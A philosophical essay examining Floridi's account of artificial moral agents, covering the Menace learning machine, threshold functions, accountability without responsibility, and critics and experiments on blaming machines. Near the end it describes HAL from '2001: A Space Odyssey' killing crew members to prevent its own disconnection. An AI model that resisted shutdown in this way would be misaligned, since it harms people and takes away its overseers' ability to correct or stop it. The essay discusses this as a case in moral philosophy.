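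The case for Menace's adaptability is clearer than the case for its autonomy. Floridi's definition of autonomy requires a change that is not a direct response to interaction. Apart from its opening move, Menace plays only after X has played, much as a fruit machine spins only after someone pulls the lever. Its randomness is real at all three levels. Floridi used chess to show that a game can look random when only the files are observed, but an observer who sees every bead in Menace still cannot predict which one will roll to the front. This randomness alone does not make Menace autonomous, because a random response to an input is still a response.

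Whether Menace is autonomous also depends on whether its operator counts as part of it. A stack of matchboxes does nothing by itself, and Brooks points out that the thing that learns is the combination of the boxes and an operator who follows strict rules. He shows that the operator needs no judgement, only the ability to look up positions in a table and move beads. If the operator is part of Menace, the machine makes its own moves and updates its own boxes, but if the operator is part of the environment, every change to the boxes comes from outside and Menace is not autonomous even in the tournament. Floridi includes the written rules at the system level but does not say whether the person who carries them out belongs to Menace or to its environment.

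### Paint and companies

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* also gives examples from outside games. One is SmartPaint, described in a 2001 *New Scientist* report, which looks like ordinary paint on a bridge or building. Its electrical properties change when the structure vibrates in ways that could lead to fractures, so an engineer who measures them can tell that the structure needs maintenance.

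Floridi again uses three levels of abstraction. If the observer records only the paint's electrical properties, they seem to change by themselves, so the paint is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also records the vibrations, Floridi says the paint becomes an agent, because it adapts its state to this input. If the observer adds a model of how the paint works, the observer can see that the input directly determines the changes, and the paint is no longer an agent.

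The middle verdict does not follow from the definitions. Adaptability requires a change in the transition rules, but Floridi describes only a change of state. Paint that responded to every dangerous vibration in the same way for 50 years would be only interactive. SmartPaint would parallel Menace only if we observed that earlier vibrations altered how it responded to later ones. Recording the vibrations also casts doubt on the paint's autonomy, since a change that follows each vibration looks like a direct response to it.

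Organisations fit the conditions better. On Floridi's account, a company interacts with its employees, its own departments and other organisations. It can decide internally to make changes, such as closing a branch, and can revise how it makes decisions after some have gone badly. Floridi therefore counts a company as an artificial agent at an appropriate level. This removes the human-based requirement he complained of in business ethics, since an agent need not be human to meet the three conditions. But most people would call employees and departments parts of the company. An analyst who treats them that way will have to look for its interactions with customers, suppliers and competitors instead.

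### When a changing rule becomes part of the state

Floridi generalizes from Menace that a program is not adaptable if an observer can see that a transition rule is a consequence of the program's state. SmartPaint is also finally judged not adaptable, because a fuller account of its mechanism explains its apparent adaptation as a fixed response.

So a system can gain adaptability and then lose it as its description becomes more detailed. Menace lacks it in a single game, has it in a tournament and lacks it again when the boxes are open. An observer of one game has too little evidence to detect a change in the rule, while an observer of the whole system can see that a fixed rule produces the apparent change. Interactivity is steadier, because once an input is visible, it stays visible at every lower level that keeps the same observables and boundary.

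The rule is hard to reconcile with a remark Floridi makes when he introduces adaptability. He says that adaptability may follow from the other two conditions if an agent's transition rules are stored in its internal state and the observer can see them, presumably because interactions that change the state can then change the rules. Menace fits this description at the system level. Its beads store the odds of every move, the observer can see them, and play changes them. By the earlier remark, Menace could be adaptable at this level, yet Floridi concludes that it is not.

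The two statements use "transition rule" in different senses. In the earlier remark, the rule must be something like the current odds of each move, which change. In the verdict on Menace, the rule is the fixed procedure for drawing beads and updating boxes. Both senses are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about when Menace is an agent. Under the first, Menace is an agent at both the tournament and the system level, and opening the boxes only reveals how it learns. Under the second, which Floridi needs for his general rule, Menace is an agent only while the boxes are shut.

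Under the second usage, a system can be adaptable only in a description that leaves out part of its state. The definition of a transition system does not provide for changes in its family of transitions. If a description includes everything that affects what a system does next, then anything that varies is part of the state, and the rule itself stays fixed. A company would therefore stop being adaptable, just as Menace does, if its articles, minutes and procedures for amending its own procedures were all on view. Since an agent must be adaptable, a system is an agent only at levels of abstraction that hide part of its state.

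## From agent to moral agent without a mind

The three conditions for being an agent do not mention good or evil. Menace meets them at the tournament level, yet a move in noughts and crosses is normally neither right nor wrong. To get from agents to moral agents, Floridi adds a criterion in two parts, which appear here as premises 2 and 3:

1. A system is an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level.
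2. An action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil.
3. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of morally qualifiable action.
4. Some artificial systems are agents at a suitable level.
5. Some of these systems can cause moral good or evil.
6. Therefore, some artificial systems are moral agents at that level.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Learning software and companies support premise 4, and premise 5 is hard to deny of software that controls hospital equipment. Premise 3 is the controversial one. It implies that an agent that can do good or harm needs nothing else to be a moral agent, whereas most philosophers would add a mind, free will or responsibility. (It does not let in earthquakes, which do terrible harm but fail premise 1.)

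In the criterion, "moral good or evil" must mean good or harm that matters morally, whoever or whatever causes it. In 2001, Floridi and Sanders used "moral evil" more narrowly, for the evil that responsible natural agents produce. No machine could cause evil of that kind, so premise 5 would be false by definition if the criterion used the term in that sense. The broader meaning fits another definition in the same 2001 paper, which counts an action as evil if it can damage a patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. That definition concerns harm to the patient and does not depend on the agent's state of mind.

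Floridi says his criterion is neither consequentialist nor intentionalist. It determines which agents are open to moral assessment, and people can still disagree about whether to assess them by outcomes or by intentions and principles. But the criterion is not entirely neutral. Suppose someone sticks pins in a doll, trying to kill a neighbour. The pins cannot hurt anybody, so by premise 2 the act is not morally qualifiable, although anyone who judges acts by their intentions would call it wicked.

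### H and W

Floridi supports premise 3 with a story in which an observer watches two entities, H and W, through a hospital security camera. The observer's level of abstraction, LoA₂, adds observables for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to those of the very abstract level where Alice looked like an earthquake. Both entities detect a patient in a bed and record facts about her health. Both make flexible decisions that change the room's temperature, without waiting for a stimulus. Both revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. At LoA₂, therefore, both are agents.

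Floridi then supposes that H kills the patient and W cures her, presumably as alternatives. Both changed course several times as new information came in, and neither was simply following orders. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but Floridi does not reveal which. If readers cannot tell the difference, he concludes, they must agree that the class of moral agents includes artificial ones.

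He also writes that nobody can say whether H and W are moral agents until they take part in some moral action. But his criterion requires only that they be capable of such action. A nurse on her first day is capable of helping and harming patients even if she has not yet done either. The killing and the cure are better understood as evidence that H and W have this capacity.

The story asks the reader to concede three things:

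- H and W look the same at LoA₂, apart from what happens to the patient.
- The human one is a moral agent.
- Everything that makes the human one a moral agent is observable at LoA₂.

Floridi can stipulate the first, and hardly anyone would deny the second, but the conclusion does not follow without the third. A camera may show no difference between a genuine banknote and a good forgery, but only the genuine one is money, because that depends on who printed it. In the same way, the story shows that LoA₂ cannot distinguish a human moral agent from a machine, but the machine is also a moral agent only if LoA₂ omits nothing that matters to moral agency.

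LoA₂ leaves out what the human in the hospital thinks, wants and understands, just as the speed-only description of the accelerating car left out the driver. The human still has those thoughts while the camera is running, and they may be why she counts as a moral agent.

### Goals

Floridi expects opponents to object that LoA₂ leaves out something crucial. They have to name what is missing, not just complain that the level admits machines. He considers four candidates: goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility. He thinks only the objection from responsibility is strong, and his answer to it depends on distinguishing responsibility from accountability.

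The teleological objection is that an artificial agent has no goals. Floridi replies that one could easily add goal-directed behaviour to LoA₂ as a condition, and that artificial agents often show it. A program can pursue a target and even revise it. If H and W both met this condition, the observer would still not know which was the human.

This reply answers the objection as stated. Someone who insists that a machine's goals are not really its own, or that it does not care whether it reaches them, is now raising the intentional objection. The reply does not prove that a moral agent can do without goals, but the argument about machines does not depend on this, because Floridi could add goals to premise 3 and still reach his conclusion for any machine that has them. In 2001, Floridi and Sanders included the pursuit of the agent's own goals in their definition of an autonomous agent.

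He leaves goals out for a different reason. A level of abstraction without them makes it easier to study distributed morality, since a collection of people, groups and institutions may have no goal of its own. This is a reason of convenience and will persuade only people who already want to treat such collections as moral agents.

### Intentional states

According to the intentional objection, a moral agent must do more than pursue goals. It must also mean or want to act as it does, and be aware of what it is doing. Floridi answers that this presupposes privileged access to the agent's mind, either from a God's-eye view or through introspection, which nobody can easily guarantee in practice. He prefers an analysis that relies only on specified observables, for humans as well as artificial agents. On his view, an agent that plays the "moral game" is a moral agent, whether or not it knows that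 it is playing.

There are good reasons to accept this as a rule about evidence. Nobody can inspect another person's intentions directly, and it would be unfair to demand proof from machines that people cannot supply either. But intentions can be relevant even when they are hard to discover. A court cannot observe a defendant's mind directly, yet it distinguishes murder from an accident by looking at what she said, bought and did beforehand. She may have intended to kill even if the evidence is too poor to show it.

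Floridi's own method allows him to include intentions. Observables need not be visible or measurable, so an analyst could add one for intention, with the type {meant it, did not mean it}, and would have to infer its value from behaviour. The method requires the analyst to declare this choice but does not determine which choice is right. So observation from outside cannot by itself justify leaving inner states out of the definition of a moral agent. If Floridi used it to justify this, he would be assuming his conclusion, because choosing LoA₂ already settles that a moral agent does not need a mind.

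The first of his two further replies is that intentions matter only at a second stage, when people ask whether a moral agent is also responsible for what it did. This is a real alternative to the objector's view, and it would explain why intentions seem so important without making them a condition of moral agency. But it needs its own defence, which has to come from his account of accountability.

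The other reply appeals to consequentialism. Floridi says that a consequentialist would still regard human beings as moral agents, in the sense of sources of increased or diminished welfare, even at a level of abstraction that reduced them to zombies without feelings, knowledge or intentions. The example is weaker than it looks, because a flood diminishes welfare too, and a consequentialist would need some further test to distinguish moral agents from floods. Floridi would use his three conditions, but a consequentialist could just as well ask whether something can consider the consequences of its actions. Besides, a description of people can leave out their minds without implying that they have none.

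### Freedom

In reply to the freedom objection, Floridi argues that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic, since the same state can lead to more than one next state. He says this is also true of human beings and is all he needs. He adds that artificial agents pass a familiar practical test of freedom, because they could have chosen differently and would then have acted differently. In his view, they could have chosen differently because they have information about their surroundings and meet the three conditions for being an agent. He hopes this reply avoids the debate about determinism.

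Non-determinism is a poor substitute for freedom. Floridi himself says that a transition typically looks non-deterministic because the level of abstraction leaves out the observables that would determine the outcome. In such cases, as in chess observed only by files, the supposed freedom is only the observer's lack of information. Menace's real randomness isn't freedom either, because Menace has no control over the draw.

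The practical test is more promising, because many philosophers who think people can be free in a deterministic world use a similar one. A program that deletes a message would have kept it if it had given the message a better score. If scoring is a kind of choosing, the program could have acted differently in the required sense. An objector will reply that scoring a message is not choosing, and neither the information nor the three conditions settle whether it is.

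In 2001, Floridi and Sanders discussed a much stricter standard from the philosopher John Kekes, who held that an action is autonomous only if the agent chooses it without being forced, understands its significance, and has compared it favourably with the available alternatives. Floridi and Sanders objected that this defines freedom rather than autonomy, and that many human beings would fail the test, along with every animal and machine. They also compared artificial agents to pets, which can do harm but have too little intentionality, intelligence and freedom to be morally responsible for it.

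According to the 2001 paper, machines have too little freedom, but according to the later argument, they have enough. These claims are consistent if responsibility requires a demanding kind of freedom and moral agency only a minimal kind. In that case, Floridi is claiming that a moral agent doesn't need the freedom the objector finds missing, not that machines have it, which is premise 3 again.

Richard Lucas criticised the whole approach in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology* (2012). Demir (2012) explains in the preface that Lucas thinks none of the replies to the four objections succeeds. Floridi answered that the chapter rests on serious misunderstandings and is beyond repair. Lucas seems too harsh on the reply about goals, but the replies about intentions and freedom assume premise 3, so they can't also support it.

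### The threshold function

A moral agent need not be a good one, as H demonstrates. To distinguish good agents from evil ones, Floridi uses a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a limit for that value, called the tolerance. If the observables at time t are x₁(t), ..., xₙ(t), the threshold function is f and the tolerance is τ, then the agent is morally good at that level if

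f(x₁(t), ..., xₙ(t)) ≤ τ at every time t.

One of his examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature and can regulate its own operating criteria. The threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. Suppose the thermostat monitors only one patient and records her comfort and sleep, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If the desired values are (8, 8) and the actual values are (5, 4), the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The thermostat is good if the tolerance is 5 but not if it is 4.

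The same formula gives an odd result if the patient does better than the target. Values of (10, 10) are about 2.8 away from (8, 8), so at a tolerance of 2 the thermostat would fail because she was too comfortable and slept too well. Counting only shortfalls would easily fix this, but somebody has to notice the problem and decide that extra well-being is harmless. That is a moral decision, even though it is a very easy one.

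For artificial agents, Floridi says, the observables have mathematically determined types and a formula gives the threshold function, while people set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement. He compares this with the ordering of better and worse states in the 2001 paper, which also depended on people's values. The thermostat example suggests that people also exercise ethical judgement earlier, when they choose which observables to include and how to combine them.

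It is uncertain whether anyone could write such a formula for human beings. Followers of Hobbes expect that science will one day model a person as an automaton with known states and transition rules, while their critics think this is impossible in principle. Floridi suspects that the thresholds for moral agents in general are only partly quantifiable and usually rest on some form of consensus. For example, people expect companies to offer equal opportunities and good working conditions, serve customers well and deal honestly with other firms, but nobody has expressed all these expectations as a number.

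The two versions of the paper define an evil agent slightly differently. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* calls an agent evil "if some action violates" the threshold, so one violation is enough. The 2014 revision calls an agent evil "insofar as" its actions violate it, which seems to allow for degrees. An agent that breaches its threshold once in ten years would be evil under the first wording but only very slightly evil under the second.

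### The e-mail filter

Floridi's most useful example is a program that filters out unwanted e-mail and learns its user's preferences. He describes it at a level where the observer sees all the mail that arrives and all the mail that gets through, but not the algorithm by which the filter adapts. It is interactive because it takes in messages and passes some on. It is adaptable if the user's corrections change how it sorts. For instance, it might block a newsletter, learn from the user that this was a mistake, and let the next issue through.

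The filter's autonomy is harder to establish. If it acts only when mail arrives or the user corrects it, it is just responding. It would look autonomous if it reorganised its records overnight and then treated an identical message differently, with no corrections or other mail in between. Floridi describes nothing like this, but many programs could do it. If the observer could also read the code and the stored records, the filter would no longer be adaptable, for the same reason as Menace with its boxes open, and so would no longer be an agent.

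Floridi considers the filter morally charged because people value their e-mail. It can go wrong by blocking a message it should let through or letting through one it should block. Floridi applies the 2001 rule, by which one bad transition makes an action evil, so a single misfiled message is enough to condemn the filter. He later considers this unrealistic for a program that keeps learning, and suggests using the percentage of misfiled messages as the threshold function.

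Suppose the filter misfiles 12 of 1,000 messages, an error rate of 1.2 percent. The filter is morally good if the tolerance is 2 percent and bad if the tolerance is 1 percent. Under the 2001 rule, it would be bad even if it had misfiled only one message.

The percentage also has to be measured over some period. The definition requires the agent to stay within the tolerance at all times. If the tolerance is 2 percent and the observer counts from the first message, one error among the first 49 messages makes the filter fail the definition permanently, because even one in 49 is slightly more than 2 percent. The observer must therefore judge the filter in batches or allow it a learning period. Floridi and Sanders faced a similar problem in 2001 with the idea that an agent is evil if most of its actions or intentions are evil. An agent's actions and intentions may continue without end, so anyone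 judging it has to choose a period or predict what it will do.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Of two filters that each make 12 mistakes, one may let 12 advertisements through while the other blocks a job offer and a letter from a hospital. The 2001 approach could rank one action as more evil than another. A threshold function could do so too if it weighted some errors more heavily, but people would again have to supply the weights.

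### Morality or performance?

Most of these rules look like ordinary quality control. An engineer may require a lift to stop within 5 millimetres of each floor. This requirement has the same form as Floridi's, in that a function of the observables must not exceed an agreed limit, but nobody would call the lift virtuous for meeting it. The thermostat's threshold differs because it concerns the well-being of patients, which people already consider morally important.

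Floridi's Menace example makes the problem clearer. He imagines a commercial game that runs on something like Menace, defines T(M) as the number of games after which a system with starting state M never loses again, and calls the system unethical if T(M) exceeds an agreed bound T₀(M). A program that learned too slowly would be too easy to beat, and the game might not sell. Floridi admits that the example is a little contrived. But if slow learning can be unethical because it hurts sales, then almost any product defect can be unethical for the same reason.

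An agent can also meet its threshold without doing anything useful. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 messages are junk. A filter that has learned to let everything through makes 10 mistakes, an error rate of 1 percent, so it is morally good at either tolerance. The filter that made 12 mistakes fails at the 1 percent tolerance, even if it blocked nearly all the junk.

A worse case is a filter that a government uses to block its critics' messages. If officials agree on a tolerance of 1 percent and the filter misses only 0.5 percent of the messages they want to suppress, it satisfies the formula. Floridi could reply that this tolerance does not express a genuine ethical judgement, and that a proper threshold would count every suppressed message as harm. That is a reasonable reply, but the threshold only measures whether an agent complies with the standard people have chosen, so they need some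 other way to decide whether that standard is moral.

Thresholds still have a practical use. A hospital that has to state its function and tolerance in advance cannot rely on a vague promise that its system is safe, and outsiders can object that the tolerance is too generous. But the system does not need to be a moral agent for this to work. The hospital could also set a threshold for a water purifier, which may harm patients but does not adapt.

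Lucas criticises the threshold functions as part of the same attempt to characterise morality in terms taken from computer systems. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also denies that any level of abstraction is natural, and concludes that LoA₂ is "too artificial and too simple" to count as a natural characterisation of morality. Artificiality is not a very damaging charge by itself, because Floridi chooses levels for a purpose, and a driving test is artificial too. Simplicity is a more serious charge, because LoA₂ contains nothing about what an agent understands or intends, or about why anyone should want the agent to behave differently. Floridi can accept that these things matter and still leave them out of the definition of a moral agent, but only if he can explain what it means to call an agent the source of an evil that nobody may blame it for.

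## Accountability without responsibility

The only objection Floridi considers strong concerns responsibility. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, calling it a moral agent seems empty. Floridi agrees that machines can't be held responsible. In the 2014 revision he writes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, just as nobody scolds an iPhone app. But he denies that this makes the term "moral agent" useless.

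An agent is responsible, in the sense used here, if its behaviour is open in principle to praise or blame. Holding an agent responsible may be unfair because it lacked information or had no alternative, as when a driver's brakes fail without warning. It may also be conceptually improper because the agent isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame, as with the brakes themselves. The objection to counting machines as moral agents is that blaming them is conceptually improper, whereas a moral agent must be something one could in principle put on trial.

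### Finding the source and judging it

The objector thinks that identifying a moral agent is pointless if nobody can then hold it responsible. Floridi therefore rejects as too quick the obvious reply that the objector has confused identifying the source of an action with evaluating that source. The objector knows the difference, and would accept that an investigator can establish which driver caused a crash before anyone decides whether the driver was at fault.

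Floridi says the real mistake is to assume that all prescriptive talk, meaning talk about how agents ought to behave, comes down to assigning responsibility. He calls this a "juridical fallacy". People also correct, encourage and prevent behaviour for which they blame nobody, and to do that they need to know where it comes from. He therefore separates two ideas:

- An agent is accountable for x if it is the source of x and x can cause moral good or evil.
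- To be responsible for x, an agent must be accountable for x and must also have the right intentional states.

Accountability is therefore necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is hard to reconcile with Floridi's remark, later in the same text, that society treats parents as responsible for what their young children do. If a toddler throws a stone through a window, the toddler is the source of the damage. The parents can be responsible for it only if they are also a source, perhaps because they were not watching. This answer is sensible, but it counts people as sources of harm they merely failed to prevent. By the same standard, the designers and owners of a program will often be sources of the harm it does.

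### Children, rescue dogs and Oedipus

Floridi uses three cases to show that moral agents need not be responsible. In the first, good parents teach a small child that hitting is wrong long before the child is responsible for hitting anyone. Floridi infers that the parents already regard the child as a source of moral action.

The case shows that moral language has uses besides assigning blame. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a simpler description, in which a young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. That description needs only causes and responsible agents, with no third category between them. Parents also talk to children this way partly because children can come to understand it. Floridi recognises that children may be an exception because they are potentially responsible, so he turns to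 dogs.

Search-and-rescue dogs find missing people and often help save their lives. For the dog the search is a game, and nobody thinks it is morally responsible for the rescue. Floridi still counts it as a moral agent because it is the source of a morally good action. The dog is a better example than the child because it will never grow into a responsible adult. It also shows that an agent can do good without knowing that its action is good. But the step from "source of a good action" to "moral agent" is premise 3 of his argument. Someone who rejects that premise can accept every fact about the dog and say that the moral agents are the people who trained it and sent it out.

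Oedipus, in the Greek myth, tries to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, and does both without knowing who they are. Floridi says that Oedipus is not responsible, because he did his best, but is still accountable as the only source of the evil. He defines the tragic as this tension between the two. ("Only" is doubtful, since in Sophocles's play Oedipus fails to recognise his parents because they had sent him away to die as a baby.)

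Oedipus is the weakest of the three cases. He lacked information, so blaming him would be unfair but not conceptually improper, and Floridi had already set unfairness aside as irrelevant to the objection. A court could try Oedipus and acquit him, but it could not try an e-mail filter at all. The objector can agree that a moral agent is sometimes not responsible for a particular act and still insist that it must be capable of being responsible for something.

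The examples of children, dogs and Oedipus support the claim that good and evil can come from sources that nobody should blame. But they all have minds, so the examples give no separate reason to count machines as moral agents.

### A professional code and penalties for software

Floridi next considers what treating software as accountable would mean in practice. He turns to the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, adopted in October 1992. It has 24 imperatives: eight general ones, eight more specific ones, six for leaders of organisations and two about complying with the code.

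He thinks all eight general imperatives, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, make sense for artificial agents and could form part of their specifications. He also accepts the next eight, except for the duty to improve public understanding of computing, which he is not sure one can reasonably expect of human engineers either. To enforce the code, someone would have to keep a list of member agents and remove the unethical ones. He compares this to chess, where the same Elo system can rate people and programs.

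The chess comparison works for rules that concern only results. A program can keep data private without understanding privacy, just as it can win at chess without enjoying the game. But the 1992 code also requires members to honour their contracts and assigned responsibilities, and on Floridi's own account a program has no responsibilities to honour. Once a rule such as avoiding harm is in a program's specification, it is the engineers who have to make sure the program meets it.

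For agents that break the rules, Floridi proposes penalties that parallel the ones people face:

| Severity | Human agents | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | social disapproval, to change and monitor behaviour | monitoring and modification, in other words maintenance |
| Serious | isolation | removal to a disconnected part of the network |
| Extreme | capital punishment | deletion without backup |

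Anti-virus programs already do much of this. When they find an infected file, they usually offer to notify the user, repair the file, quarantine it or delete it. Floridi adds that societies created police, courts and prisons as human dealings became more complex and less direct, and suggests the web may need similar agencies to police artificial agents.

These measures are practical, but none of them depends on moral agency. An anti-virus program will quarantine an infected spreadsheet, which is not an agent. Floridi himself says that re-engineering a harmful program is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, and a river is not a moral agent on his theory. If a thousand identical copies of a program are running and one does harm, it is also unclear whether that copy or all of them would be accountable and subject to the penalties.

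Floridi ends with HAL, the ship's computer that kills members of the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dennett had asked who is to blame when HAL kills. Floridi concludes that HAL is accountable, though not responsible, if it meets the conditions for being an agent.

The conclusion that HAL is not responsible does not follow from those conditions. Responsibility depends on intentional states, and LoA₂, the level of abstraction in the hospital story, has no observable for them. At that level, we can say that HAL is accountable but not whether it is also responsible. In the film, HAL learns that the astronauts plan to disconnect it and acts to stop them, which looks very much like intention. To rule out responsibility, Floridi must also claim that HAL lacks the right intentional states. Even if he is right, the verdict does not identify anyone to blame, so Dennett's question remains unanswered.

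### Being answerable to somebody

In politics and law, to be accountable is to be answerable to someone. Floridi later used the word this way himself. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define it as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a court or an electorate. The agent must justify its conduct to the forum, which supervises it, asks questions and passes judgement. They list three necessary conditions:

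- Authority recognition: the agent accepts that the forum may hold it to account for the tasks delegated to it.
- Interrogation: the agent is exposed to scrutiny from outside. Someone who answers only to herself is not accountable at all.
- Limitation of power: the forum can monitor and evaluate what the agent does, so the agent cannot use its delegated powers arbitrarily.

A mindless program can undergo scrutiny, and people can limit its powers. But it can't recognise anyone's authority, and although it may print out a record of its calculations, it does not thereby justify its conduct to anyone. In one example from Novelli and colleagues, a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and the data behind the system are discriminatory. The bank is accountable to the customer, who can request an explanation and may get the decision revised. When they list the possible accountable agents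 in AI, they include designers, managers, development firms and shareholders, but no AI systems. (They are less strict elsewhere, where they describe accountability as a virtue that AI systems must acquire.)

The two senses of accountability also relate differently to responsibility. In the 2004 theory, anyone who is responsible must also be accountable. In the 2023 paper, a person can be morally responsible without being accountable to anyone in particular. People can also be accountable without being morally responsible, for example under strict liability, where the law makes them pay for damage that was not their fault.

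Floridi could fairly reply that he is free to define a technical term, and "source" could replace "accountable agent" in most of his argument without loss. But he also offers the theory as an answer to the question of whom to hold accountable when something goes wrong. If a hospital's software harms a patient and she asks who is accountable, she probably wants someone to explain what happened and put it right. Identifying the software as the source may help an engineer repair it, but it does not give her anyone to deal with.

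### Is the term empty?

In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues (2020) revive the objection Floridi tried to answer. They conclude that moral agency is an empty concept once separated from responsibility, and they want to reserve the words "agent" and "agency" for humans.

One of their examples is a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and also downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned it. If an observer sees only the CVs and the ratings, the program counts as an agent on Floridi's theory, and its discrimination makes it a moral agent. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when a system of this general kind does harm:

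- the technical system itself
- the users who have to rely on it
- the managers who decide to use it
- the organisation
- the data scientists
- the people who supplied the training data, often unknowingly
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithms

In Floridi's theory the system is accountable but not responsible, so it comes off this list and the other seven remain. The critics therefore do not see how a moral agent without responsibility helps anyone to find the culprit. Floridi would answer that finding culprits is not the only purpose of ethics, and that the critics commit the juridical fallacy by assuming it is. But their criticism does not depend entirely on that assumption. They also argue that people can reprogram a faulty system or switch it off without calling it a moral agent, and that ordinary ethics already examines the whole chain of causes before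 it assigns responsibility. This second criticism is more damaging, because the critics grant that the program's behaviour matters morally and question only what calling it a moral agent adds.

They are less convincing when they compare programs to avalanches, chainsaws, diseases, rabid dogs and falling roof tiles, which also cause suffering although nobody calls them moral. Most of these plainly fail Floridi's conditions, since a roof tile, for example, does not learn. The dog probably qualifies, but Floridi already accepts that dogs can be moral agents.

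They also worry that the theory gives people an incentive to avoid responsibility, because those who should answer for a system can blame the system and be excused too early. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr similarly argues that the more people humanise more recent AI systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to dodge responsibility.

Strictly speaking, Floridi excuses nobody. A program can be accountable for a death while its makers are responsible for releasing it untested, and he says his analysis shows the need for a better account of what creators owe. But he also lists, among the advantages of his theory, that people can stop the regress of looking for a responsible individual whenever something evil happens. This is an advantage if every human involved acted properly, since it would then be unjust to insist on finding a culprit. Investigators cannot know that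 until they have looked, though, and if they stop early they may miss a company's carelessness.

### Do people blame machines?

In experiments, people readily blame machines, though Floridi thinks it would be ridiculous to do so. According to the abstract of *Road rage against the machine*, recent research in moral psychology has found that people tend to blame intelligent autonomous machines more than other people for identical harm. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) describes a study of driving assistants in which participants consistently regarded the AI assistant as a tool, yet still assigned it some responsibility. They held it significantly more responsible for good outcomes, such as avoiding an accident, than for bad ones, but showed no such difference with the human driver. Longin, one of the researchers, speculated that people have looser standards for giving credit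 than for assigning blame.

Other experiments have tested whether people blame humans less when they can blame a machine. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports on experiments by a researcher named Joo, who sometimes told participants an AI's name, age, height and hobby to make its mind seem more human. Participants tended to blame such an AI considerably more. When they had to divide a fixed amount of blame among those involved, they also tended to assign less to the company. But when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company as much as they did without those details.

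*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studied judgements about causes, which are closer to what Floridi means by accountability. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause, even if both performed the same action. They also judged the developer to be a major cause, despite the developer's distance from the outcome. The developer's involvement made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and a component that acts, participants considered the acting component the greater cause.

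Not all of these findings carry over to agents as independent as H and W. Earlier research had mostly looked at a single agent or at a machine under human supervision. Meier, Wylie and Laham therefore ran three studies with 628 participants, reported in *Who's to Blame*, on cases where a human and a machine both act autonomously and contribute to the harm.

Experiments can't refute Floridi's claim that blaming a machine is conceptually improper, since people may often blame things that do not deserve it. But he also makes the empirical claim that people do not blame artificial agents, and this appears to be wrong. This matters for his theory because he wants people to call a program the source of an evil without blaming it. The driving study suggests that even people who think of a machine as a tool have trouble separating the two judgements.

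### Faultless responsibility

Twelve years after the original paper, Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposed a way to assign responsibility for distributed moral actions, in which interactions that are neutral in themselves add up to good or harm that nobody intended. He explains the difficulty with two inferences that fail:

- If Alice means to cause a, and a causes b, it does not follow that Alice means to cause b.
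- If Alice means to cause a, Bob means to cause b, and a and b together cause C, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause C.

Thousands of people may each mean only to drive to work, but together they create a traffic jam that holds up an ambulance. If ethics covers only intentional actions, no one is responsible for the delay. Floridi proposes to start instead from the condition of whoever or whatever an action affects. He imagines a machine with four states, of which S₁ is evil, S₂ and S₃ are neutral, and S₄ is good. If an action moves the machine from S₂ to S₁, an observer can tell that things have become worse without knowing who acted or why.

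He then treats the group of agents as a neural network, whose many connected nodes turn an input into an output. Responsibility passes backwards from the output to the nodes:

1. Identify the distributed action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible, unless an agent can show that it was not involved.
4. Correct the action.
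5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory.

The third step resembles strict liability. Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule, and to know that everyone else knows it, so that people will restrain themselves and one another before any harm occurs.

He illustrates the idea with two Dutch cases. Traffic rules in the Netherlands allow two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held each of three cyclists fully responsible for riding abreast, including the two whom the third had joined, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case about four boats moored side by side where the limit was three, it had held only the fourth boat responsible, because correcting the situation would have been much harder for the other three.

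These rulings support a less radical idea than responsibility without fault. All four boats contributed to the violation, but the court considered how easily each crew could have ended it. This is close to the ordinary requirement that people must have some control over an outcome to be responsible for it. The cyclists had such control, so it is doubtful that they were faultless.

The comparison with neural networks is also loose. In training by back-propagation, a computer calculates how much a small change in each connection's weight would affect the error, and adjusts that weight accordingly. If E is the error, w is one weight and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, the new weight is

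w − η · ∂E/∂w.

When a real neural network learns, different weights receive different corrections, whereas Floridi starts by giving every agent the same full responsibility. He allows later adjustments, including dividing responsibility in proportion to each agent's ability to avoid the harm, which would be closer to how these networks learn.

Floridi considers the objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they did not intend. He answers that some cases are tragic and unfair, and that in the others a rule everyone knows prevents harm rather than punishing failure. He adds that people already blame presidents and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about, so his proposal only spreads this practice more evenly. He admits that the proposal could make people too cautious. If a single use of a common pasture made someone fully responsible for its ruin, nobody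 would use it. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, much as businesses insure themselves against liability.

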